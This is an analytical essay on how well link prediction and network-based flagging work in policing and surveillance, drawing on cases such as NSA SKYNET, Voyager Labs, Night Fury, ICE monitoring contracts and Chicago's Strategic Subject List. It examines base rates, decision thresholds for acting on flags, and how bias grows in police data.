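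Researchers trained models on links in the social network VK up to a certain date, then predicted later ones. A classifier using simple formulas such as common neighbours had an AUC of 0.87 but an average precision of 0.063, while node2vec had 0.77 and 0.006. The same formulas had an average precision of 0.74 and 0.79 on two other networks, where the researchers hid links at random instead of splitting the data by date. The networks differ in other ways too, so splitting by date cannot explain the whole drop. But the VK test is the closest of the three to what police would face, and its results were by far the worst.

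How informative the AUC is also depends on the test set. *Evaluating link prediction* (2025) reports that on an email network, the correlation between AUC and precision at the top of the list fell from 0.77 with a balanced test set to 0.46 with an imbalanced one.

Newer methods have the same problem. Mattos and colleagues found that the advantage of graph neural networks often disappears when the test includes every unlinked pair, and that simple formulas often do better. The graph neural network that Ribeiro's team tried on the Brazilian files has been evaluated only on balanced tests, so its high scores are weak evidence of how well it would rank real leads.

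For a suspect's real contact to stand out, the contact's score must make up a noticeable share of the suspect's total score with everyone. Menand and Seshadhri also prove that if even half the people have one contact who stands out in this way, the length of the embeddings has to grow almost in proportion to the number of people. Lopes and colleagues used 256 numbers for each of up to 23,666 people. The proof covers scores made by multiplying two embeddings number by number and adding up the results. It does not cover the trained classifier that Lopes and colleagues put between the multiplication and the score, but Menand and Seshadhri's experiments with the same kind of multiplication did no better.

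### Scoring pairs by degree alone

Another flaw of balanced tests is that they favour methods that simply pick out busy accounts. Suppose a forum has 100 accounts, of which 90 have one link each and 10 have 30 links each. The ten busy accounts have 300 of the 390 link ends. If a researcher hides a random link, each end has a 77% chance of being a busy account, compared with 10% for an account picked at random to make a false pair. A program can therefore separate most real links from false pairs by counting each account's links, without learning who deals with whom.

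*Implicit degree bias in the link prediction task* (Aiyappa, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested 26 methods on 90 networks. One method, preferential attachment, uses only the number of connections each of the two people has. It had an average AUC of 0.83 and came 13th, ahead of half of the more advanced methods.

They also worked out what to expect in theory. In many networks the degrees roughly follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve with some spread σ. Their formula for preferential attachment then simplifies to

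AUC = Φ(σ)

where Φ(σ) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below σ. With σ = 1, which means that someone one standard deviation above the middle has 2.7 times the typical number of links, the AUC is 0.84. With σ = 2 it is 0.98. The more unequal a network is, the better this crude formula scores, and forums such as Nulled.io are very unequal.

Aiyappa and colleagues corrected the test by choosing false pairs from a list in which each person appears once for every link they have. People with many links then appear as often in false pairs as in real ones. Preferential attachment fell to an AUC of 0.54, close to guessing, and ranked last. The embedding method node2vec rose from 17th to 5th, so its AUC on the usual test was low partly because it relies less on how many links people have.

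An officer who reads a forum for a week will know who the busiest members are, so a system that mostly flags them adds little, even if its AUC is high. Sinha and colleagues found that simple formulas also over-represented the best-connected tenth of people at the top of their lists, compared with the links that actually formed.

### Contacts of contacts

Investigators can skip the scoring and look at everyone within two or three steps of a known suspect in the network. If everyone has 50 contacts, up to 2,500 people are two steps from the suspect and up to 125,000 are three steps away. If five of the 2,500 are accomplices, treating the whole group as suspects gives a precision of 0.2%.

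The real number is often lower because people share contacts. But it can be much higher than the average suggests because a few accounts have many of the links, which is also why preferential attachment does well on benchmarks. In the forum of 100 accounts, the average account has 3.9 links, while an account reached by following a link has 23 on average. One moderator among a suspect's contacts could add most of a forum to the total.

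How an analyst defines a link affects how many flags are wrong. When Manatova's team linked everyone who had posted in the same thread on Antionline, the average user had hundreds of links, so the people within two links of a user could easily include the whole forum. Linking only users who had exchanged private messages or completed trades would produce far smaller groups, but police rarely have those records at the start of an investigation.

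Link prediction can be a sensible way to narrow down the 2,500, since someone who shares six contacts with the suspect is usually a better lead than someone who shares one. Whether it is good enough depends on its precision among the few people the unit then looks at.

### The argument over finding terrorists

Critics of counter-terrorism programs made the base-rate argument long before anyone tried these methods on forums. One of the best-known critiques is *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (Jonas and Harper, 2006), by IBM scientist Jeff Jonas and Jim Harper of the libertarian Cato Institute. They opposed searching data for unknown patterns and using them to predict who is a terrorist. They considered this a poor way to find terrorists and thought it would waste money, infringe privacy and misdirect staff. Schneier (2006) recommended the passage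 making this argument in *CATO Report on Data Mining and Terrorism*.

Jonas and Harper wanted agencies to get better at finding and combining information about specific suspects, and they did not object to following links from a known suspect. They pointed out that the US government already had information about key members of the September 11 plot, and that the hijackers were closely connected to one another in many ways. Network analysis can help agencies find and combine this information because it starts from someone they already have evidence about.

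A National Research Council committee that included a former president of MIT and Seattle's police chief criticized scanning the general population for suspicious patterns, but not data mining directed at particular suspects (Reason, 2009). It wrote that automatically picking out terrorists from their digital tracks "is not possible."

Taipale (2007) defended predictive tools in testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, arguing that counter-terrorism needs them and that technical controls such as tamper-proof audit records could keep them under familiar forms of oversight. Harper (2007), in written answers to the same committee, said that secrecy made it difficult to determine which programs used data mining, let alone whether it worked. Public evidence therefore could not settle the dispute.

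Some figures became public in 2015, when The Intercept published *SKYNET* (2015), a set of leaked slides from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The slides describe a program that looked for al-Qaeda couriers in Pakistani phone records, which show offline contacts and movements rather than forum activity. The NSA trained a random forest on known couriers, then added phone numbers from its own reports that mentioned couriers. The false alarm rate in the table is the false positive rate at a threshold that misses half of the known couriers. "Targeted" numbers are those the NSA had already selected for surveillance.

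| Method | False alarm rate | Targeted numbers in the top 500 | Targeted numbers in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50% | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Trained on known couriers | 0.18% | 5 | 1 |
| Trained on couriers and numbers from reports | 0.008% | 21 | 6 |

The NSA ranked 55 million phone numbers, so even these low false alarm rates would flag many innocent people, about 99,000 at 0.18% and 4,400 at 0.008%. If there were 1,000 couriers in the data (an invented number, since nobody outside the NSA knows the real one), the program would find 500 of them. About 0.5% of its flags would be correct at the higher false alarm rate and about 10% at the lower one.

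The figures support much less than either the NSA or its critics might like:

- The miss rate rests on very few cases. The NSA had seven known couriers and held out one at a time, so finding or missing one person moves the recall by 14 percentage points.
- The false alarm rate comes from 100,000 randomly chosen Pakistani numbers, which the NSA assumed belonged to innocent people. At 0.008%, that is eight people.
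- Six of the top 100 were already targets, about 46 times more than chance. That is a real improvement in ranking. But a targeted number need not belong to a courier. If the chance figures refer to all 55 million numbers, they imply that about 70,000 were already targets.
- Nothing in these figures shows who the other 94 were. Some may have been couriers whom the NSA did not know about.
- The extra training numbers came from the NSA's own reports. If some of them were also among the targeted numbers that the NSA counted as successes, the improvement is partly circular.

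Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* quotes a related criticism from Patrick Ball of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. Ball said that there are too few known terrorists to train and test a model, and that testing on records already used for training would make the results worthless.

The slides named Ahmad Zaidan, an Al Jazeera journalist whose work involved contact with al-Qaeda. The Intercept (2015) noted that the slides contained no evidence for listing him as a member and that he already had a watch-list number. The number suggests an existing file, so the program probably did not discover him. But his case shows how a reporter's calls and travel can look like a courier's.

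Some critics claimed more than the slides support. The blog post *Probabilistic mistakes kill (possibly many innocents)* (2016) warns of thousands of wrongful executions, but the error rates do not show what the NSA did with its list. The post also concedes that the slides may be a very incomplete fragment of the story.

Munk (2017), in *100,000 false positives for every real terrorist*, reviewed the literature on software claimed to predict terrorism and found practical and statistical problems with it. A ratio like the one in the title depends on the assumed number of terrorists and the assumed error rates, so it is not a measured property of algorithms.

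The terrorism argument applies only partly to crime forums. The Intercept's *The White House Asked Social Media Companies to Look for Terrorists* (2016) describes a hypothetical search for something as rare as one post in 100 million. On Nulled.io, about 4% of people who posted had openly disclosed crime at least once, so a model that would be useless on the general public might be quite helpful there. But rarity would again be a problem if police used the model to look for hidden links or moved it from crime forums to ordinary social media.

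### Suspicious patterns on the road

Police in the United States now use software that flags people on their driving patterns alone. Its data come from automatic number-plate readers, so this too is offline evidence. Greenwood (2026), in *Police using AI to flag 'suspicious' drivers who haven't broken law*, notes that these cameras also have ordinary uses, such as finding stolen cars. Stanley (2026), in *Police Are Increasingly Pulling People Over Because AI Deems Their Driving Patterns*, a report for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), objects to using them to generate suspicion where there was none. According to Stanley, the camera company Flock advertised in 2025 that it could alert police to suspicious travel and infer people's associations from vehicles often seen together. The second feature infers links from co-occurrence, much as a forum analyst does from shared threads.

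Stanley describes several innocent drivers whom police stopped, including a young woman on a road trip and a seller of oilfield supplies who had driven from Houston to a smaller Texas town and returned the next day. AP's *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with suspicious travel patterns* reports that the Border Patrol stopped people for reasons that included driving on backcountry roads, being in a rental car and making short trips to the border region.

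Honest drivers also make short trips to the border. Suppose that one driver in 1,000 is smuggling something and that one honest driver in 20 makes such a trip. Even if every smuggler made one too, only about 2% of the drivers flagged for it would be smugglers. These numbers are invented, but smugglers are surely a small share of drivers, and short border trips are surely common.

The ACLU warns, in the words of Tom's Hardware's *Police reportedly pulling motorists over because AI algorithms deem their driving patterns*, that such systems "will sweep in more innocent people than wrongdoers". This is very likely true, but Stanley's cases cannot prove it because they show only that the software flags innocent people, not how often. Measuring that would require the number of drivers flagged and the number of those who turned out to have done something illegal.

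### What a sound test needs

A police force that is considering one of these systems could reasonably ask its supplier for a test with five features.

1. The test uses later data. The developer trains the model on everything up to a certain date and tests it on what happened afterwards. Yang and colleagues consider hiding random links a last resort, for networks recorded only once. The model must also see only information that existed before the date. The test by Sun's team on Nulled.io did not meet this condition.

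2. The negatives are realistic. Ideally the model scores every pair or person it would face in use. If that takes too long, a random sample can stand in for them, provided that it keeps the true proportion. Sinha and colleagues drew 500,000 pairs and required at least ten real links among them, because with fewer the results are mostly noise. If investigators will only ever look at contacts of contacts, the test should contain only those.

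3. The main result is precision at the caseload that the unit can handle, and the unit fixes that number before the test. A supplier who can choose k afterwards will choose a flattering one. The right caseload also depends on the harm that a wrong flag does.

4. A simple baseline takes the same test. For pairs, this could be the product of the degrees or the number of common neighbours. For people, it could be the number of replies they receive. A buyer needs to see this comparison, because network analysis may add little to simple counts, as it did on the drug market Evolution.

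5. Investigators check the leads without knowing where they came from. A unit could mix 50 leads from the model with 50 from the baseline and 50 chosen at random, and write down beforehand what counts as confirmation. The random leads supply the comparison that the study of the Italian wiretaps lacked. Leads that nobody can settle should have a category of their own, because an unconfirmed link is not necessarily false. Fifty is also a small number. If 20 of the 50 leads from the model hold up, the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 54%. And since the random leads will include people whom nobody has any reason to suspect, the checks should use only material that police already lawfully hold.

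## What do police do with the flags, and what do mistakes cost?

A good test might show that 40% of a model's top 50 leads hold up. Whether that is accurate enough depends on what officers do with the leads. That rate would be excellent if they were only choosing whose public posts to read this week, but unacceptably low if they were deciding which homes to enter by force.

### When is a flag good enough to act on?

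Decision theory has a standard rule for this. Let p be the probability that a flagged person is guilty, F the harm of acting against an innocent person (a false positive), and M the harm of leaving a guilty person alone (a miss). If police act, the expected harm is (1 − p) × F. If they do nothing, it is p × M. Acting is better when the first number is smaller, which rearranges to:

act if p > F / (F + M)

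How sure police should be before acting depends only on how bad a wrongful action is relative to a missed offender. If a wrongful search is nine times as bad as a missed offender, police should search only when the probability of guilt is above 9/(9 + 1), or 90%. If wrongly sending a warning message is a tenth as bad, they should send one whenever the probability is above 0.1/(0.1 + 1), or about 9%.

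The other two ratios in this table are invented in the same way.

| Response | Harm to an innocent person, if a missed offender counts as 1 | Act when the probability of guilt is above |
|---|---|---|
| Reading someone's public posts | 0.01 | 1% |
| Warning message | 0.1 | 9% |
| Questioning at home | 1 | 50% |
| Search of the home | 9 | 90% |

The hypothetical model flagged 585 members of a forum, 90 of whom were offenders, so its precision was 15%. On these ratios, its list would justify reading posts and sending messages, but not visits or searches.

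Precision is an average over the whole list, though, and the rule applies to each person on it. On a list with 15% precision, the flags at the top might be right 60% of the time and those at the bottom 2%. A unit that messages everyone on such a list will send some messages that the rule forbids.

The rule also assumes that acting against a guilty person prevents all of the harm. Usually it prevents some of it. If e is the share that it prevents, the condition becomes:

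act if p > F / (F + e × M)

If a warning message prevents a tenth of the harm, the probability that a flag is right must be above 0.1/(0.1 + 0.1), or 50%, instead of 9%, to justify sending it. If the message prevents nothing, the threshold is 100%, and police should not send it. A force therefore needs evidence both that its flags are right and that its response works.

People also disagree about the ratio. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, report that some scholars think wrongly marking someone as a future offender probably does less harm than overlooking a real one. They add that someone at "very high risk" of homicide might have a risk of only 1% a year. At 1%, the rule permits a response only if it harms a wrongly chosen person less than a 99th as much as a missed homicide would. An offer of job training surely passes. Repeated street stops are harder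 to judge, because police would stop 99 people who were never going to be involved in a homicide for every one who was.

### Voyager Labs in Los Angeles

Voyager Labs, which sells social media analysis, offered to guess a person's beliefs for police, partly from the beliefs of that person's contacts, according to the Brennan Center's *LAPD Documents Show What One Social Media Surveillance Firm Promises Police* (2021). The Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University's law school that campaigns against this kind of monitoring, got the company's sales material by suing the Los Angeles Police Department.

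Voyager claimed it could measure the strength of people's ideology, and the "passion" behind it, from their posts, their online friends and even people they weren't directly connected to. It also advertised a colour-coded score for "ties to or affinity for Islamic fundamentalism or extremism", which its software produced without human review.

One of its two case studies concerned Bahgat Saber, a Muslim Brotherhood activist who had urged his followers to infect officials at Egyptian embassies and consulates with Covid-19. Voyager collected the public profiles of his nearly 4,000 Facebook friends in a searchable dataset, but found no one it could label an extremist threat. It then analysed the friends' connections and suggested that the ideology of these strangers was a sign of Saber's.

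That step would link almost anyone to extremists. If each of the 4,000 friends had 300 friends, there could be up to 1.2 million friends of friends. If one person in 10,000 held extremist views, that group would include about 120 extremists by chance. The analysis was also unnecessary, because Saber had publicly called for the infections under his own name, and his posts were much better evidence than the views of his friends' friends.

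The other case study was of Adam Alsahli, who attacked a naval air station in Corpus Christi, Texas, in May 2020. Voyager analysed his accounts after the attack and presented his behaviour as the kind that would invite a risk assessment. According to the Brennan Center, much of what it picked out was ordinary religious content and references to his Arab background. Even if these items had been more specific, a study of one known attacker could not show how many harmless people post the same things.

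The Brennan Center found no proof in the material for the claim that software could judge someone's ideology within minutes. Voyager gave no false positive rate or precision. It's hard to see how it could have measured either, since it would have needed a large set of people whose beliefs had been established independently.

Los Angeles police tried Voyager's software for four months in 2019, according to the Brennan Center. The Daily Beast reports that the software let officers monitor people through fake accounts, and that the department spent nearly two years after the trial trying to arrange a formal partnership. Meta, which owns Facebook, later sued Voyager over its collection of user data. Meta said in its complaint that the people affected included parents, retirees, union members and employees of news organisations.

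Police in Washington, DC, bought similar services. Truthout's *Documents Expose How DC Police Surveil Protest Activity, Social Media Profiles* describes officers who for years collected data on individual users and their networks of friends. A critic quoted by StateScoop objected that what people do online need not match their real relationships. The leaked forum databases support that objection, at least for forums.

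### Night Fury

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tried to have a similar system built. In September 2018 it hired the University of Alabama at Birmingham for a project named Night Fury. Vice's *‘Night Fury’* reports that the contract documents called for a method of ranking potentially "pro-terrorist" accounts by risk score.

A tool called the "Facebook Group Expander" in the documents was to use connections to find such accounts automatically, along with the Facebook groups where they interacted. The university was to send DHS a constant supply of lists. It had a similar task on Twitter. This resembles how Klausen's team collected ISIS-linked accounts, by tracing who followed whom. But a Facebook group is a much looser link than a follow, because a group about a war will contain supporters of one side, opponents, journalists and people with relatives there.

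The contract required the university to document performance measures for the automated identification, but no results seem to be public. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center told Vice that "pro-terrorist" has no definition. If she is right, nobody could have labelled a test set consistently, and an accuracy figure would have measured little more than agreement with the labellers.

DHS stopped the work in October 2019 and ended the contract that December. The following March, its internal watchdog, the inspector general, received a complaint about the project. According to the inspector general's 2022 audit, *S&T Needs to Improve Its Management and Oversight of R&D Projects*, the complainant said the project had collected millions of social media records, including posts, videos and photos. The project's privacy assessment was still under review at the time of the audit. The audit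 puts the project's cost at $443,000, while Vice gives a potential value of $3.4 million, the most the contract could have paid.

Night Fury probably led to no arrests, since it was a research project that ended early. The harm came from collecting the data, which affected everyone whose posts were included, whether or not an officer ever received a score.

### Monitoring contracts in 2025 and 2026

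Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which is part of DHS, now buys several tools of this kind. In September 2025 it paid $2 million for two products from Penlink, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project (2026). One of them, Tangles, lets a user put social media accounts on a watch list, analyse the sentiment of a post and try to identify faces. ICE also uses ShadowDragon's SocialNet, which 404 Media describes as a way to map a person's activity, movements and relationships. It also has Babel X, which links social media profiles and location data to a Social Security number, according to Truthout's report on a lawsuit by several unions.

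beSpacific's *ICE is building a social media panopticon* quotes press reports of an ICE plan for about 28 contractors, 12 in Vermont and 16 in California, some of them available at all hours. To find a target, they might search the accounts of the target's relatives, friends and co-workers. NextShark's *ICE plans round-the-clock social media surveillance of immigrants, activists* points out that this could mean scrutiny for people with no enforcement history.

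This inference is more modest than Voyager's, because a cousin's holiday photograph can reveal an address whatever the cousin believes. But the cousin is not a wrong flag in the usual sense, since ICE never suspected the cousin of anything. A precision figure for the targets would therefore leave out most of the people under observation.

The largest well-documented order covers what people write more than whom they know. YAC News' *ICE sought real-time social media watch and daily logs of criticism* (2026) describes a May 2025 work statement that asked for real-time monitoring of nine platforms, including Facebook, X and Reddit. Contractors were to report negative references to ICE every day, rate posts as positive, neutral or negative, and track users' emotions and posting frequency over time. In September 2025 a Virginia firm, Amivero, won the order, worth up to $8.19 million over three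 years. Contractors prepare files on the people they flag, with details such as home location, workplace, vehicle registration and any criminal record. Maxwell's *UC Berkeley Investigation Finds ICE Plans to Monitor Social Media Users* (2026) reports that these files can also include deleted messages.

DHS denies trying to suppress free speech. It says its officers face coordinated violence and that death threats against them have risen by 8,000% since January 2025. When asked, it would not give the number of threats behind that percentage, which could mean a rise from 1 to 81 or from 1,000 to 81,000. Without the count, nobody outside DHS can work out the base rate, or how many critical posts the contractors read for each real threat.

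Lauren Regan, a civil rights lawyer who has represented several people the government investigated over their posts, said the cases she had seen involved rudeness about ICE and nothing close to a true threat. Her clients are not a random sample, since a person who made a serious threat might well hire a different kind of lawyer. Still, a negative opinion of ICE is so common that it is only a very weak sign of danger. YAC News also reports that agents from the office that ran the contract have tracked critics to their homes, a hotel and a polling station, which goes far beyond reading public posts.

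ICE keeps adding tools. *ICE contract reveals AI social media monitoring capabilities, raises surveillance questions* (Kimery, 2026) describes a contract with Hootsuite that includes visual recognition and analysis of historical data. No published error rate seems to exist for any of these products as ICE uses them.

### When online association became evidence

The best-known harm from online association came from human judgement rather than software. *How the NYPD is using social media to put Harlem teens behind bars* (Popper, 2014) describes the case of Jelani Henry, a young man from Harlem whom New York police arrested in 2012 on a charge of attempted murder. Henry's brother belonged to a neighbourhood crew, and prosecutors used Henry's Facebook activity, including posts he had liked, to argue that he was a member too. A judge refused bail, and Henry spent about 19 months in jail on Rikers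 Island before the court dismissed the case.

Likes are weak evidence of membership for someone in Henry's position because a crew member's brother would probably like the crew's posts anyway. Suppose nine in ten members like such posts, and so do six in ten of the brothers and neighbours who never joined. A like then multiplies the odds of membership by only 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. If an officer put the chance of membership at 20% beforehand, the like raises it to about 27%. Crew membership is also not evidence of having fired a gun. New York's police keep a gang database, as London's did, so such an association can stay on record long after a case ends.

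In April 2016 hundreds of officers raided a Bronx housing development and the streets around it, and federal prosecutors charged 120 people as members or associates of two gangs. The authorities called it the largest gang operation in the city's history. The crimes in the case included the killing of Sadie Mitchell, a 92-year-old woman who was hit by a stray bullet in her home. Prosecutors used Facebook posts and online videos, among other evidence, to tie defendants to the gangs.

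Babe Howell and Priscilla Bustamante reviewed the court records for *Report on the Bronx 120 Mass "Gang" Prosecution* (2019). About two-thirds of the 120 defendants were not convicted of a violent crime, and in the end prosecutors did not allege gang membership for about half of them. Some convictions were based on marijuana sales.

These figures are not a false positive rate, because most defendants pleaded guilty, and a plea bargain can leave out a violent act that prosecutors could have proved. Many of those without a violent conviction had also broken some law. The study does show that all 120 defendants were publicly given a group label that fitted only some of them well, and that those who turned out to be on the edge of the group still faced a federal gang case, often while in jail.

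### Chicago's list of likely shooters and victims

Nobody has run a proper trial of what happens to people whom police flag from their online connections. The closest evidence is an evaluation of the first version of Chicago's Strategic Subject List, which linked people by joint arrests rather than online activity. The theory was that people arrested with someone later involved in a shooting were at higher risk themselves.

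*Tragic, but not random* (Papachristos, Wildeman and Roberto, 2015) found that 70% of Chicago's non-fatal gunshot victims came from co-arrest networks containing less than 6% of the city's population. A city that could find those people in time might save lives. But 6% of Chicago is about 160,000 people, and the police department's 2013 pilot chose 426.

Saunders and colleagues, from RAND, evaluated the pilot in two ways:

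- They modelled the city's homicide trend from its own past and checked whether it changed after the list came in.
- They used propensity score matching, which compares each listed person with unlisted people whose records gave them a similar chance of being on the list. They did this for five outcomes related to gun violence.

Being on the list made no difference to a person's chance of being shot or killed, and the homicide trend did not change. The one clear difference was that listed people were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The researchers suggest that some officers may have used the list to find leads in shooting cases.

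That finding could mean that the list pointed officers to people who really had fired a gun, or that it drew suspicion to people because they were on it. The evaluation cannot show which. *Patrolling the Future* (2020), an undergraduate thesis at Duke University, offers some evidence for the second explanation. It compared people on either side of the cut-off for the list and found that those eligible for it were 2.07 times as likely to be found not guilty of all charges. People with earlier drug arrests accounted for this result. Police may have arrested listed people on weaker evidence, but this is a single study and courts acquit for many reasons.

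The pilot was also too small for the evaluation to detect much. If the people on the list had a homicide risk of about 1% a year, police would expect four killings among them, and the evaluation could not have distinguished a programme that prevented two from chance. The result for shootings is firmer because shootings are more common. The Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy's *Individuals*, part of a catalogue of policing studies, rates the evaluation as rigorous and lists it under no evidence of effect, which is a fair summary.

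The list identified people at unusually high risk but missed almost everyone who was killed. Of the 405 people killed in Chicago in the year from March 2013, three were among the 426 on the list, so its recall and precision were both about 0.7%. About 0.015% of all residents were killed that year, which means the listed people were nearly 50 times as likely to be killed as the average Chicagoan. Police could reasonably have offered them help on that basis, but not treated them as future killers.

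The programme offered help to some and did other things as well. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department’s Predictive Risk Models* (2020) found these uses:

- "Custom notifications" connected people at risk with social services. But a person who had received one could face harsher charges after a later arrest.
- A programme run with prosecutors to detain and imprison repeat offenders could count the score among ten criteria.
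- From March 2015 officers wrote scores into the narrative part of arrest reports, where any agency with access to the reports could read them.

A notification visit that only offers help might do an innocent person very little harm. The harm is greater if the visit also counts against that person the next time police make an arrest, and the same 0.7% cannot justify both kinds of visit.

The list also grew, and it became less clear what a score meant. By July 2018, 399,412 people had one, because everyone police had arrested at least once in a four-year period received a score, including people with no history of violence. People who had been shot but never arrested did not get a score. The scores did not change from August 2016 until January 2019. One district commander estimated that 95% of scored people were gang members or associates, and an intelligence officer said that all of them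 were. In the department's own data, the figure was 16.3%.

By the fifth version, the model no longer used joint arrests, although commanders' only training material still described it as using them. RAND had tested a network model on 426 people, but for most of the programme the city used a different model to score hundreds of thousands. The department was already using version 5 when RAND's evaluation appeared, and nobody evaluated versions 2 to 5 while they were in use.

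The $3.8 million in federal grants that paid for the models ran out in September 2019. The department had no plan for running the system without them and had never received the algorithm from the university that built it. It shut the programme down on 1 November 2019, two months before the inspector general's criticisms came out, which included unreliable scores and weak controls on access. KSL's *Chicago police end effort to predict gun offenders, victims* notes that the *Chicago Sun-Times* had fought a long legal battle to get a copy of the list.

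### What a miss costs

The harms described so far come from police acting on flags. The harm of not acting is harder to report because when police miss an offender, no file records that they ignored a flag. Inquiries occasionally reveal such cases.

In May 2013 two men murdered a British soldier, Lee Rigby, in a London street. The UK Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee (2014), in its *Report on the intelligence relating to the murder of Fusilier Lee Rigby*, found that one of them, Michael Adebowale, had discussed killing a soldier in a private online exchange with an extremist abroad five months earlier. Both men had already come up in earlier investigations, but the security services learned of the exchange only after the murder. The committee saw a significant possibility that the services could have prevented the attack if they had known about it.

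A case like this is the best argument for link prediction. A score that moved Adebowale up the list of known suspects might have led someone to investigate him further, and the downside of doing so is fairly small when a person is already under suspicion. The case is a weaker argument for scoring the general public, because the same score would move thousands of harmless people up the list with him.

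Following links has also led police to offenders and victims. Welcome to Video was a dark web site that sold videos of child sexual abuse for Bitcoin. Investigators used Bitcoin's public ledger to trace payments to the site back to the senders. The US Department of Justice's 2019 announcement, *South Korean National and Hundreds of Others Charged Worldwide*, reports 337 arrests and the rescue of at least 23 children whom the site's users were abusing. If police had held back for fear of false positives, those children would not have been rescued.

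The links in that case were payments to a site that sold nothing else, so a link was nearly the crime itself, which is not true of a shared thread or a liked post. Investigators could follow each payment to an account at a currency exchange and ask who owned it, without having to predict anything.

Police in Richmond, Virginia, had a smaller success by mapping a wanted man's ordinary acquaintances. *Social Network Analysis* (Johnson, Reitzel and colleagues, 2013), an article in the FBI's magazine for police, describes how analysts identified the people closest to him and officers visited them. The man surrendered after losing his likely hiding places. Police already had evidence against him and used his contacts only to find him. The article was written by people involved in the work, who had no reason to collect examples of failed searches, so it shows that the method can help but not how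 often.

### Warnings to people who buy attacks

Responses that do little harm when a flag is wrong deserve more attention, because they are the only ones that most current models might be precise enough to justify. The best evidence on such responses comes from booters, websites that knock other people's websites or game connections offline for a few dollars a month. Many of their customers are young, and some seem not to know that buying an attack is a crime.

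Between late 2017 and mid-2018, Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) paid for Google adverts telling people in the UK who searched for booter services, which sell denial-of-service attacks, that the attacks were illegal. In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019) used five years of attack records to study how police action had affected the market. During the campaign, the number of attacks on UK targets stopped growing, while the number in the United States kept rising.

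This is encouraging, but the study compares only a few countries and one campaign, so something else could have slowed the growth in Britain. It also counted attacks, not customers, so it doesn't show who stopped. But an advert does almost no harm to a wrongly targeted person. If seeing one is a thousandth as bad as a missed offender, and the advert prevents only 1% of the harm from an offender, the threshold is 0.001/(0.001 + 0.01), or about 9%. A good share of the people who search for a booter by name are probably thinking of using one.

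Other measures in the same study had smaller or shorter effects. Well-publicised court cases had no consistent effect, and closing a single booter reduced attacks only briefly. An FBI operation in December 2018 cut attacks by a third for at least 10 weeks. When HackForums shut the section where booters advertised, attacks fell worldwide for 13 weeks. The forum's owners removed this marketplace without anyone having to decide which of its visitors were criminals.

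Later operations had weaker results. In *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025), Vu, Thomas and colleagues studied two international waves of closures that began in December 2022. The first cut attacks worldwide by 20–40%, but the effect lasted about six weeks at most. The second had very little effect. More than half of the sites closed in the first wave came back, after a median of one day, but with far fewer visitors.

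In a randomised experiment, Maimon, Alper and colleagues (2014), in *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, also found that warnings had mixed effects. They set up computers for intruders to break into and showed some intruders a legal warning. The warning shortened their visits but did not make them leave at once or come back less often. In the decision rule, e was therefore above zero and well below one.

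The NCA has also set up fake booter sites. Someone who registers on one receives no attack, but the agency then has their details and can send a warning. A warning is more personal than an advert, and a record of it could do harm later, as happened in Chicago. But it is based on something the person did, so p is high. It would be too low if the agency sent the same message to everyone who had shared a forum thread with a booter's owner, on the suspicion that they were customers. Fewer than 5% of people who shared a thread on the leaked forums ever messaged each other, so even if every one of those contacts had been a purchase, p would be below the 9% needed to justify a warning.

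## Are the errors spread unequally, and can that be corrected?

A police force's flags might be correct 40% of the time, while most of the wrong ones are for people from a single community. The force would notice this only if it counted wrong flags separately for each group. Bias can enter a network model in several ways, even if its data doesn't include race or religion.

### How bias gets into a network

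Police files contain the people police have looked at and the contacts they found. Suppose a unit has spent ten years watching crews on one housing estate. Its files will hold hundreds of links there and hardly any on the next estate, so a model trained on them will rate links on the first estate as more likely. Link prediction increases the imbalance because it suggests new links only among people already on file.

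Because people tend to connect with others like themselves (homophily), an imbalance in police records spreads to people police have never looked at. Take two communities of equal size with equal numbers of offenders. Police know of 50 suspects, 40 in the first community and 10 in the second. Each suspect has 20 contacts, 16 of them from the suspect's own community. If no two suspects share a contact, they have 680 contacts in the first community and 320 in the second, so 68% of the people flagged by a tool for knowing a suspect will be in the first. Deleting ethnicity, neighbourhood or faith from the data would not change this, because the links already reflect those differences.

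Busy and open accounts are also easier to flag than quiet ones. Hassane Amadou and colleagues criticise methods that rank forum members by influence because such methods tend to miss small and covert groups. If two people commit the same offence, the one who posts in public under a recognisable name is more likely to be flagged than the one who keeps to closed chats. Experienced offenders have the most reason to stay quiet, so this bias hurts police work as well as the people wrongly flagged.

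Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that models trained on widely used sets of labelled tweets were up to twice as likely to label tweets by African Americans offensive as tweets by others. A model trained to detect threats or gang talk could fail in the same way, for example by flagging a joke or a song lyric as a real threat.

HADES drops non-Latin characters, so its profile of a member who writes mostly in Russian contains only a username, a few activity counts and whatever they wrote in English. Police could easily overlook an offender whose profile is this sparse. HADES might also group an innocent member with strangers only because their profiles are equally sparse. Nobody knows which error is more common, because the developers tested HADES only on English-language forums.

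### How a small imbalance grows

If police add their findings to the data that a model learns from, an early imbalance in that data can grow. Suppose a unit monitors two online communities, North and South. Each has 1,000 members who are not yet in police records, and 100 of those are offenders. For historical reasons, police already have 12 offenders on record from North and 8 from South. In each round, the model directs 80 of the unit's 100 checks to the community with more offenders on record. One check in ten finds an offender in either community.

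| | Checks (North / South) | Offenders found | Offenders on record | North's share of the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 12 / 8 | 60% |
| Round 1 | 80 / 20 | 8 / 2 | 20 / 10 | 67% |
| Round 2 | 80 / 20 | 8 / 2 | 28 / 12 | 70% |
| Round 3 | 80 / 20 | 8 / 2 | 36 / 14 | 72% |

After three rounds, North appears to have more than twice as many offenders as South. Its share of the apparent offenders would keep rising towards 80%, and the unit would never discover that the two communities are alike. In those three rounds, police have checked 216 innocent people in North and 54 in South, which is 24% of North's innocent members and 6% of South's. Precision was 10% in both places, so a supplier who compared only precision could truthfully report no difference.

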